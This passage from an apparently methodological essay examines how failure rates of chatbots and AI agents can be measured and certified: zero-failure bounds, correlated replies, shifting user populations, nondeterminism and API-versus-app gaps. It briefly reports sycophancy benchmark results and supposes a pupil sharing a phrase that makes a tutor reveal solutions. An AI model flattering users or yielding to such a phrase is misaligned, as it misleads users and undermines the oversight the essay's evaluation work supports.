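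Leakage can be accidental. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a 2017 pneumonia detector whose developers split 112,120 chest X-rays at random into training and validation sets. The images came from only 30,805 patients, so many patients were in both sets, and the model learned to recognise features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, performance dropped. A provider that splits chat logs message by message would make the same mistake.

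NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which organisations give NIST data sets that nobody else can see, and NIST uses them to test models that developers submit. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results for a single model. Keeping the data secret prevents the most obvious way for test items to end up in training data. But NIST reuses the same data for successive models, so the test set is still fixed, and a developer who submits several versions could learn a little from each published score.

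NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the first three tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Such tasks suit a vault of stored data because an image stays the same whatever the model writes about it. A vault could also hold the opening message of a conversation, but not the user's later messages, which depend on the model's replies.

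### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The limit is 0.5005% with 597 clean trials and 0.4997% with 598, so 598 is the smallest number that supports a claim of a failure rate below 0.5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to any doctor who reads of an operation with no complications so far, with the limit estimated as 3/n when there are more than 30 patients.

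Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models and finds that clean results are stronger evidence than some critics allow. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. Rare failures are much harder to exclude. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing the same test. For a model that fails once in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

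These figures hold only if the trials are independent and come from the population of inputs that the system will receive in use. Nessler and colleagues recognised that this condition would be hard to meet for chatbots. They consider it feasible to test replies to "typical first prompts" and suggest that an assessor could certify a chatbot for that domain. But a user dissatisfied with the first reply rewords the request or adds another, which they describe as a directed search for the desired output. They think it nearly impossible to predict what such a search will produce.

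A certificate for first prompts would cover only the first reply in a 20-turn conversation. A provider might try to test the other nineteen in the same way. Suppose a chatbot answers patients' questions about their medicines, and its provider must show that fewer than 0.5% of its replies are harmful. If the provider checks 600 replies and finds no harmful ones, the chatbot passes under the formula.

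### Replies from the same conversation

Now suppose the 600 replies come from 30 conversations of 20 turns each. If the chatbot has misunderstood which drug a patient takes, several replies in a row are likely to be wrong. The correction is the one applied to the tutor's 12 errors in the previous section, which statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two replies in the same conversation. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 600 replies are then worth about 90 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.5% to about 3.3%.

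Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each conversation has its own failure rate, varying around an average. With the same ρ, that model gives a limit of about 1.7%. A tester who doesn't want to assume a value for ρ can count each conversation as a single trial. Thirty clean conversations then show only that fewer than 9.5% of conversations contain a harmful reply. None of the three limits supports the claim the provider wanted to make.

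The provider cannot estimate ρ from its own clean test, because 600 identical verdicts contain no variation to correlate. The value of 0.3 is not measured either. *GEMCo* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.03 to 0.04 within counselling conversations, but for categories of content and emotion, not for failures. Values that low would put the limit at 0.8% to 0.9%, still above the requirement. A pilot study may also be too small to provide a precise estimate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations in which this was usually true of pilots for trials that randomise whole groups.

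### The same chatbot with different patients

Suppose instead that the replies really are independent, but that the risk depends on who is asking. The chatbot gives harmful replies 4% of the time to patients who are confused about their doses and 0.1% of the time to everyone else. If confused patients send 2% of the messages, the overall rate is

0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.18%,

well within the requirement. Then clinics start recommending the chatbot to elderly patients, and the confused patients' share rises to 15%:

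0.15 × 4% + 0.85 × 0.1% ≈ 0.69%.

The chatbot now fails, although nobody has altered it, because the share of confused patients has passed about 10%. The original test would have given little warning, because only about 12 of its 598 random trials would have involved confused patients. There was a 61% chance that all 12 would go well, and 12 clean trials would rule out only failure rates above 22% among these patients.

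Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a system that inspects metal parts for scratches. If 80% of the parts are blue and the rest are red, the system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. A tester who samples equal numbers of each colour gives the red parts more weight, perhaps too much if they are rare. Their specification of the population therefore has to include the sampling strategy, because nobody can interpret the score without it.

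For the medicines chatbot, the provider could test each group separately and publish both rates, and each clinic could then weight them by its own mix of patients. This works well if the provider knows in advance which groups matter. However, a patient may not mention being confused, and the highest-risk groups may be ones that nobody thought to separate.

Kaur compared prompts from two widely used safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with, so this difference doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad. But finding no failures in one population of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two.

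### Long conversations

A requirement per reply can also conceal how often a patient comes to harm. Let each reply carry a 0.2% risk, comfortably below the 0.5% limit. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in T turns is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ᵀ,

which is 3.9% for 20 turns and 33% for 200. Conversations of very different lengths do occur. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations that ranged from 5 to 507 exchanges, with a median of 35. At the median length the risk would be 6.8%, and in the longest conversation 64%. Only four people produced these conversations, so the lengths show what is possible and not what is typical.

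When harmful replies are correlated within conversations, the same average rate per reply affects fewer conversations. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 and an average of 0.2% per reply, the beta-binomial model puts a harmful reply in only 1.1% of 20-turn conversations, but those conversations contain between three and four harmful replies on average. The rate per reply is therefore not enough to work out how many people are affected. If the risk grows as a conversation goes on, a test that uses only short conversations would miss most of it.

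Published results can leave the unit being counted unclear even without long conversations. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its early chatbot Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the number that matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

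### Replaying logged conversations

A provider with an earlier product on the market has thousands of recorded conversations, including long ones and ones with vulnerable users. It can replay them through a new version to get inputs of every length inexpensively, but the recorded users were responding to the earlier system, so their messages may not be realistic replies to the new one.

A tester can run a replay in two ways. The tester can keep the old system's replies in the transcript and have the new version write only the next one. The conversation then makes sense, but the new version is continuing a history that it might never have produced. The tester can instead insert the new version's replies and keep the user's messages, but those messages may no longer fit the replies. For example, a pupil may thank the tutor for a hint after the new version has given the whole solution.

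The error can be large. In the tutoring system from the first section, cutting hints from 80% to 20% lowered the share of attempts among second messages from 74% to 26%. Suppose the new version makes a mistake in 2% of its replies to attempts and 10% of its replies to anything else. On the old logs, it makes mistakes in 0.74 × 2% + 0.26 × 10% ≈ 4.1% of its replies. With live pupils, it makes them in 0.26 × 2% + 0.74 × 10% ≈ 7.9%.

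Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by reweighting the logs. Each recorded conversation gets a weight equal to the probability that the new version would give the recorded replies, divided by the probability under the old version. In this example, every hint multiplies the weight by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and every full solution multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which recovers the correct 26%. But the weights quickly become very uneven as conversations get longer. If the tutor faces the same choice at each turn, every reply divides the effective sample size by 3.25, so after five replies 10,000 logged conversations have an effective sample size of about 28. The problem is worse with free text, because a new version will hardly ever produce the old reply word for word.

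A provider can still use logs to check whether the new version repeats a known mistake when given the same transcript. Opening messages are also fairly safe to reuse, as long as users haven't learned to start conversations differently.

### Usage models from software reliability

In 1993 John Musa set out the operational profile, which describes how a program is used by listing the operations users carry out and the probability of each. Testers run the operations in those proportions so that the failure rate in the test resembles the one users will experience. If 60% of an AI tutor's sessions are homework help and 10% are exam practice, then 600 of 1,000 test sessions should be homework help and 100 should be exam practice.

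A list of operations leaves out their order, but engineers also developed a version for sequences. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) defines the population for software testing as all possible scenarios of use, each with its frequency. The tester represents these scenarios by identifying the program's possible states, the permitted moves between them and the probability of each move. This produces a Markov chain, from which a computer can generate any number of complete sessions.

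Such a chain can succeed where replay fails because it keeps the pupils' habits separate from the tutor's, whereas a log mixes them together. For the tutor, the chain would record that pupils reply with an attempt 90% of the time after a hint and 10% of the time after the solution. When the provider changes how often the tutor gives hints, the tester changes only that part of the chain, and it correctly predicts 26% attempts.

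It works because two kinds of reply are enough to predict what pupils do next. A program with menus and buttons also limits its users to a few moves. But a patient's answer to a paragraph about blood thinners may depend on its wording, its tone and something the patient said ten turns earlier, and no manageable list of states could capture all of these. A language model that simulates the patient can produce plausible answers, but the tester then has to show that real patients would answer the same way.

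### When release changes the population

Even a perfect usage model assumes that the 90% and the 10% stay fixed. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical account of what happens when they don't. They called the subject performative prediction, because the predictions help produce the data later used to judge them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the research that followed. The central object in that research is a distribution map D, which assigns to each model the population that arises once that model is in use.

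Let θ be the old version's parameters, θ′ the new version's, and ℓ a measure of how badly the system does on a case z. A test before release, on data from current users, measures

the average of ℓ(z; θ′) for z drawn from D(θ).

After the release, users experience

the average of ℓ(z; θ′) for z drawn from D(θ′).

A larger sample makes the first average more precise without bringing it any closer to the second.

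A provider may try to keep up with changes in user behaviour by retraining on new data. Suppose the provider of an AI tutor adjusts it every month so that the share of pupils who receive full solutions matches the share who said they were stuck the month before. Only 20% are really stuck, but others pretend to be when solutions are easy to get. If g is the share who receive full solutions in a given month, let the share who say they are stuck be 0.2 + 0.5g. Starting from 10%, the share receiving full solutions rises to 25%, then 32.5%, then about 36%, and settles at 40%. If pupils reacted twice as strongly, it would rise by 20 percentage points a month until nearly everyone asked for the solution.

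Perdomo and colleagues call a resting point like the 40% performatively stable, and prove that repeated retraining reaches one if the population reacts weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved. At such a point, this month's data predict next month's. A stable system can still work poorly, since half of the pupils who say they are stuck in this example are pretending. Random samples from a settled population can support a sound claim about a tutor that has run unchanged for a year. They are much weaker evidence about its replacement, because users have not yet reacted to it.

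### Sampling users and whole conversations

A defender of statistical certification can answer many of these objections by treating a whole conversation, rather than a single message, as one sample. The tester draws users at random from the people who will use the product, has each hold a real conversation with the version under assessment, and marks each conversation as a pass or a fail. If 598 independently chosen users each have one conversation and none fails, the provider can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of conversations fail. If each conversation has 20 turns, someone has to check 11,960 replies.

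Sampling whole conversations instead of single inputs solves several problems. Correlation between replies in a conversation no longer matters, because each conversation counts as one trial. Long conversations enter the sample as often as they occur. Every user reacts to the system being assessed, so the auditor doesn't need to replay recorded conversations. A properly random draw also includes vulnerable users in their true proportion. The method of Nessler and colleagues can accommodate this change by replacing "one random input" with "one random conversation".

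Schessl's results suggest how much the choice of unit can matter. When he treated every exchange as a separate observation, 65 associations between measurements of the conversations and labels for manipulative behaviour looked statistically significant. After he corrected for correlation between exchanges and resampled whole conversations, 30 of them no longer did. One user had supplied 79% of the exchanges, so even the conversations in that collection were not fully independent. The effect varies with the material, and the correction changed few or no results on three public collections of dialogue.

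Sampling whole conversations still requires a list of future users, which doesn't exist before release. The provider has to use volunteers or customers of an older product, who may differ from the eventual users. The calculation also assumes that users don't influence one another. If one pupil finds a phrase that makes the tutor reveal its solutions and tells the class, 30 conversations may fail together, although all 30 might have passed in a test a week earlier.

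Each trial takes longer when a system stores memory between conversations. If an AI tutor keeps notes on each pupil, a conversation in May depends on those in October, so the natural unit to sample is the pupil's whole history with the system. A random sample of 598 such histories, each covering a school year, would be excellent evidence, but it takes a school year to collect, and the provider must not change the tutor during that time.

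Nessler and colleagues designed their method mainly for "locked" systems, whose function does not change in use. They think an assessor might tolerate a small amount of controlled updating, but they also say that only a new statistical test can measure a change's true effect. A provider that took this literally and changed its chatbot every week would need 598 new conversations for each test, or about 31,000 a year.

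## Repeating a test and getting the same result

A provider that has collected 598 clean conversations still doesn't know whether repeating the test tomorrow would give the same result, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt in several ways even when the account and settings haven't changed.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ. The software turns the scores into probabilities,

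exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

and draws a token at random. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours the top scorer. If only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1, the first wins 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at zero temperature, which should make the output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's open Qwen models 1,000 times at zero temperature and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as "New York City".

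The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one is selected, and that choice affects the tokens that follow. A tester's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. Repeatability conditions require the same operating conditions, which here include other customers' traffic that the tester cannot see or control.

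The engineers then rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, software for running models on one's own server. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the chips also change the responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because an early rounding difference can change the working that follows.

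A provider can add two further sources of variation without telling anyone. It can route requests, for instance by sending easy-looking questions to a cheaper model at busy hours, and it can replace the model behind an unchanged name. What a tester can do about each source depends on access:

| Source of variation | Ordinary website or app | API | Model on the tester's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
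| Random choice of tokens | Usually no control | Zero temperature, where the model offers the setting | Full control |
| Batching and hardware | No control | Only if the provider runs batch-independent routines | Controllable, at some cost in speed |
| Routing | No control | Only if the provider guarantees a fixed route | Does not arise |
| Model updates | No control | A dated version, if the provider offers one and keeps it unchanged | The tester keeps the file |

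Removing the randomness can also make a test worse. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to some request 2% of the time at the temperature its users get. At zero temperature it writes the same reply on every run, so the test is repeatable. But that reply is probably harmless, in which case no number of runs will reveal the harmful one.

### Repeatable outputs and repeatable rates

The alternative is to leave the randomness in and measure how often the chatbot fails. A repeat test then needs to reproduce the failure rate, but not each output.

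Take two tutoring systems that both score 90% on 100 questions. The first has a 90% chance of getting any question right, every time. With p = 0.9, its test-retest agreement (how often two runs match) is

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%.

The second system always gets the same 90 questions right and the same ten wrong, so its agreement is 100%.

If one system has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and another always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and fails the rest, a single run cannot distinguish them. On 100 fresh questions, both would score 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. To tell them apart, the tester has to repeat the same questions. The first system's score will still vary by about 3 points from run to run, while the second's will stay the same.

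The two providers would need to respond differently. Asking three times and taking the majority verdict would raise the first system to 97% but would not improve the second. The second system's provider can instead look up the ten failures and fix them, or warn schools about those topics.

Real systems fall in between, with a different pass probability pᵢ for each item. Agreement is then 1 minus twice the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Agreement can fall to 50% when the score is 50%, but no lower than 82% when the score is 90%, so high agreement may reflect little more than a high score.

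Overall rates can vary less between repeats of a test than the individual outputs do. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures the stability of models' reasoning, differences between whole repeats accounted for only about 1% of the variance in results. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after accounting for task, system and item. Part of that quarter presumably comes from individual answers that changed in opposite directions between runs and cancelled out in the total.

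### How consistent agents are

According to *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, results on items with a simple right or wrong answer should change little from run to run. This does not hold for agents, which take many steps to reach the answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer over several turns. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Reasoning models have no such setting and ran on their defaults.

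Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scored each task's consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all the runs end the same way and approaches 0 the more evenly they split between success and failure. The average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87.

These scores are not agreement rates, but they can be converted. Suppose an agent approves the same refund request in three runs and refuses it in two. The five runs form ten pairs, of which four agree, so agreement is 40%, although the consistency score is only 0.04. For five runs and a consistency score s, the conversion is

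agreement = 1 − (5/4) × (1 − s)/2,

which puts the 15 agents between about 72% and 92%. (Putting p̂ straight into the formula for p gives 78% to 94%, which is too generous because it counts each run as agreeing with itself.) The least accurate agent succeeded on only 17% of tasks, yet its agreement was about 88%, since it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own failures, improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents lost between 4% and 24% of their original accuracy when a language model rewrote the instructions with the typos and shorthand of real users. Real users rarely repeat a prompt word for word, so a test that only repeats identical prompts misses some of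 the variation they encounter.

Five runs are too few to verify a pass criterion such as success "on at least 95% of runs", which Rabanser and colleagues suggest. By the zero-failure formula, a tester would need 59 clean runs of a single task to support that claim with 95% confidence. Five clean runs rule out only success rates below 55%. Some of the variation on GAIA may also come from web pages that changed between runs, while zero temperature may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

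The study's first version also contained a mistake. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored no better than an even split. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it and still shows the main trend.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The same researchers sent it in March, before the correction. NIST's draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how much results vary on each task. The case for repeated runs doesn't depend on the faulty formula, since without them nobody could distinguish the two tutors above.

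### Splitting the variance between items and runs

NIST had already published a suitable method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all the similar questions that could have been in it. It recommends estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model.

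In its simplest form, such a model gives question i a pass probability pᵢ with

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + bᵢ,

where μ reflects the system's ability and bᵢ how easy the question is. The bᵢ come from a normal distribution whose variance the model estimates from the data. If that variance is close to zero, every question has about the same chance of success, as with the first tutor. If it is very large, nearly every question either always passes or always fails, as with the second.

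Converted back to passes and fails, the variance of a single result has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where p̄ is the average pass probability. The first part is the variance between questions, and the second is the variance between runs of the same question. Both tutors have a total of 0.09, but for the first it all lies between runs and for the second it all lies between questions. NIST's *New Report* gives a real example in which models averaged about 83% on two tasks. One involved reading small tables and the other judging whether arguments were logically valid. The results for any one table question were more consistent than those for any one logic question, while the table questions differed more from one another.

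The split shows a tester what to pay for. With I questions and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions) / I + (variance between runs) / (I × R).

Running 100 questions ten times each, instead of once, would cut the first tutor's standard error from 3 points to 0.95, but the second tutor's would stay at 3 if the score is meant to cover similar questions outside the test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between items made up 59% to 95% of the variance on a programming benchmark, depending on the model. Even endless reruns would then reduce the standard error by at most 23% (1 − √0.59). For voice agents, however, *EVA-Bench* (2026) found more variance between repeated trials than between scenarios on all nine of its metrics. One benchmark is not enough to show that live conversation causes the difference, but an assessor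 of an interactive system shouldn't assume that a few runs are enough.

### Adding users, conversations and dates

For an interactive system, the same model can take further terms:

log-odds of a pass = μ + item + user + conversation + date.

To estimate each source of variation separately, the tester has to observe several conversations per user, mark several replies per conversation and test on several dates. Measuring an effect that depends on a combination, such as one user having trouble with one kind of question, requires repeating that combination. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds terms for the model and for its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools). It could not separate the effect of the three-way combination of task, model and scaffold from run-to-run noise, because repeats of the same combination were rare. *Brittlebench* (2026) has the same limitation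 because it ran each wording of an item only once.

Suppose a laboratory recruits 50 users, who each hold four conversations of ten replies with a tutor. To keep the sums simple, work in percentage points instead of log-odds. Let the standard deviation be 10 points between users, 15 between one user's conversations, 24 between single replies and 2 between dates. If all the testing happens on one day, the variance of the overall pass rate is

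10²/50 + 15²/200 + 24²/2,000 + 2²/1 ≈ 7.4,

which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. But a laboratory with only one day's data cannot see the last term. It would report 1.8 points and be overconfident about every other day. Spreading the same conversations over five days would bring the true figure down to 2.1.

Testing on five days would still give only a rough estimate of how much results vary from day to day. In simulated data from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the confidence interval for the variance between three models ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Reruns of a single set-up can also mislead. In the same simulation, agreement across runs looked excellent, at 0.91 to 0.94, even though the largest source of error was differences in how the models ranked the answers.

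A date term suits small, haphazard changes, such as those due to server load, but not a model update. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the effects of items, wordings and reruns, which shrink with averaging, from the effects of choices such as the model and the temperature, which don't. An update changes the model, so averaging doesn't remove its effect. If a tutor passes 95% of the time before an update and 85% after it, the average of 90% describes neither version. The laboratory should report the two rates separately if it knows about the update.

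### What a laboratory would have to report

A rate counts as repeatable only relative to a stated margin. If s is the standard error of a single estimate, two independent estimates of the same rate should differ by less than

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

in 95% of cases. With 100 questions and one run of each, the first tutor has an s of 3 points and a margin of about 8. Scores of 87 and 93 are then compatible. With 1,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 2.6 points, and the same six-point gap would suggest that something had changed, perhaps the model itself. Repeating a test is therefore one of the few ways to detect a silent update from outside.

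Another laboratory could check such a margin only if the first one reported:

- what it counted as a failure, and whether the rate is per reply, per conversation or per user
- where the items came from, and whether the rate is meant to cover others like them
- the model version, temperature, hidden instructions and starting memory, as far as the laboratory could know them
- whether it used the API or the ordinary interface, since the two can behave differently
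- the dates and times of testing
- the number of items, users and runs, with the variance at each level
- the result of every run, so that others can recalculate the figures.

A laboratory that tests through an app often cannot supply the third item, and should say so. Its estimate may still be a fair record of what the app did at the time. But if another laboratory later gets a different result, the difference will be hard to interpret, because the second laboratory cannot tell whether it tested the same system.

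### Can a laboratory measure a distribution?

One could argue that none of this threatens the metrological ideal. Nobody can predict when a particular atom in a radioactive sample will decay, yet laboratories measure decay rates and agree on them. On this view, auditors should measure the probability distribution from which a chatbot draws its replies, and random outputs only mean that they need more samples.

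The argument works when the prompt, history, memory and model version are fixed, because those conditions define one distribution of outputs. The failure rate then has the "essentially unique true value" that the ISO/IEC procedures require. Batching changes the distribution slightly through rounding, but this should affect the failure rate at ordinary temperatures much less than it affects the exact text at temperature zero.

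The comparison with a sample of atoms is weaker for the failure rate in actual use. The sample's composition doesn't change in response to the laboratory's instruments, and a supplier can't replace the sample overnight. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability of working without failure under specified conditions, and that agents have "no fixed demand distribution" over which to calculate it. They don't see this as a reason to stop measuring, since software reliability engineering also began with simple defect counts. But getting the same failure rate repeatedly on 500 stated prompts doesn't establish the rate in public use.

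A repeatable rate may also be the wrong requirement when the output decides something about a person. Suppose an AI marker passes a certain essay on 90% of runs. Knowing that figure precisely would not help the school explain the result to a pupil whose essay was marked once and failed. An assessor of a marking tool would need to set a minimum for test-retest agreement as well as for accuracy. The same minimum would be a mistake for a brainstorming tool because its users want different ideas each time, as Rabanser and colleagues accept.

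## The model that is tested and the product people use

Most testers send questions to a chatbot through its API, the interface developers use to connect their own programs to it, while most people use a website or app. Both may be labelled with the same model name, but the provider adds several layers to the website or app that are absent from a plain API request, and it can change those layers without changing the model.

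### Between the message and the reply

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, trace a request through nine stages, from the box the user types in to the display of the answer. The layers most likely to change what the user reads are these:

| Layer | In the app | In a plain API request |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Picks the model that answers, for instance by subscription or topic | The tester names a model |
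| Hidden instructions | Set the tone and rules before the user's first word | None, unless the tester writes some |
| Memory | Adds stored facts about the user or past chats | None |
| Retrieval | Finds documents or web pages and adds passages to the prompt | None, unless the tester sets it up |
| Tools | Let the model run code, search or act | Off, unless the tester asks for them |
| Filters | Block or replace messages and replies | Sometimes weaker or absent |

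In the notation of the first section, a plain API test leaves the memory m and the hidden instructions s empty, and routing may mean that it also uses different parameters θ from the product. Filters act after the model generates its reply, so the user may never see the text that the API would have returned.

These layers can move a failure rate in either direction. Suppose a model tested through the API gives harmful replies to 2% of risky requests. In the app, a filter that catches nine in ten of them would cut the rate to 0.2%. But suppose the app also sends 70% of requests to a cheaper model that fails 8% of the time, and the filter catches only half of the harmful replies. The rate is then

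(0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 8%) × 0.5 = 3.1%.

Researchers have seen several of these layers differ between the two routes. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* found that Google had put safeguards for election questions on the web version of its chatbot Gemini but not on the API. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in how Gemini and ChatGPT moderate sensitive statements on the two routes. OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT may pass sensitive conversations to a different model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the API does the same.

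Testing through the API can be appropriate. A company that builds a tutor on a supplier's model also reaches that model through the API, then adds its own instructions, memory and filters. An assessment should cover the model together with these additions. A school would learn little about the tutor from tests of the supplier's consumer app.

### The same questions through the API and the website

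Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems through both routes. Six of the benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers cut these from 28,659 questions to 858 informative ones because testing through a website is slow. The other three cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. The researchers asked every question five times through each route.

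The researchers tried to make the route the only difference. They opened new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, and sent each question down both routes within seconds. They also switched off web search, except in Gemini, which has no such switch, so they asked it not to search. One scoring program marked both sets of answers. When a researcher checked 1,280 of its readings by hand, 98.7% were right.

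On average, API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Test-retest agreement was 2.1 points higher, at 96.9% against 94.8%. The figures below show how far the API was ahead of the website for each system, in points:

| System | Accuracy | Test-retest agreement | Largest accuracy gap on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.7 (common misconceptions) |
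| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 | 19.0 (ambiguous sentences) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 28.4 (sycophancy) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 10.8 (sycophancy) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 11.0 (sycophancy) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 | 19.0 (sycophancy) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 | 7.8 (sycophancy) |

A few results strongly affect the averages. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the mean of the benchmark gaps falls from about 3.5 points to 2.4. On school science questions the gap was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The loss of agreement occurred mostly in ChatGPT, since the other five systems lost only about one point each. In a few cases the website did better. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, gave less biased answers there, scoring 93.9% against 91.5%.

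The oddest result is the 19-point gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking on ambiguous sentences, where it scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. If the website had silently switched off the model's reasoning, the score should have been around 85%, which is what the model got through the API without reasoning. The published standard error implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five runs, whereas independent errors on 133 questions would produce about 3. Errors therefore seem to have clustered within runs, as they might if the route or the server changed from run to run.

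The order of the systems also changed. The rank correlation between the two routes, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 for expert knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 for a general knowledge test where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. A little noise can reorder scores that close together, so the low correlation reflects the benchmark as much as the website.

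Wang, Baumann and colleagues compare the gap between the API and the website with the effect of changing models. Through the API, the average absolute difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant was 4.5 points, while GPT 5.4 Thinking scored an average of 5.0 points lower on the website than through the API. The 19-point result accounts for much of that 5.0-point average, and the website gap was the larger of the two on only four of the nine benchmarks.

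### Trying to reproduce the website with API settings

The difference between the website and the API would matter little if testers could copy the website's settings into an API request. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried this using versions of the hidden instructions that other people had published online. Adding them lowered test-retest agreement by 1.9 points, to roughly the website's level, but the researchers report that the average accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 individual results they publish give lower averages, about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but also show that the instructions did not close the gap.

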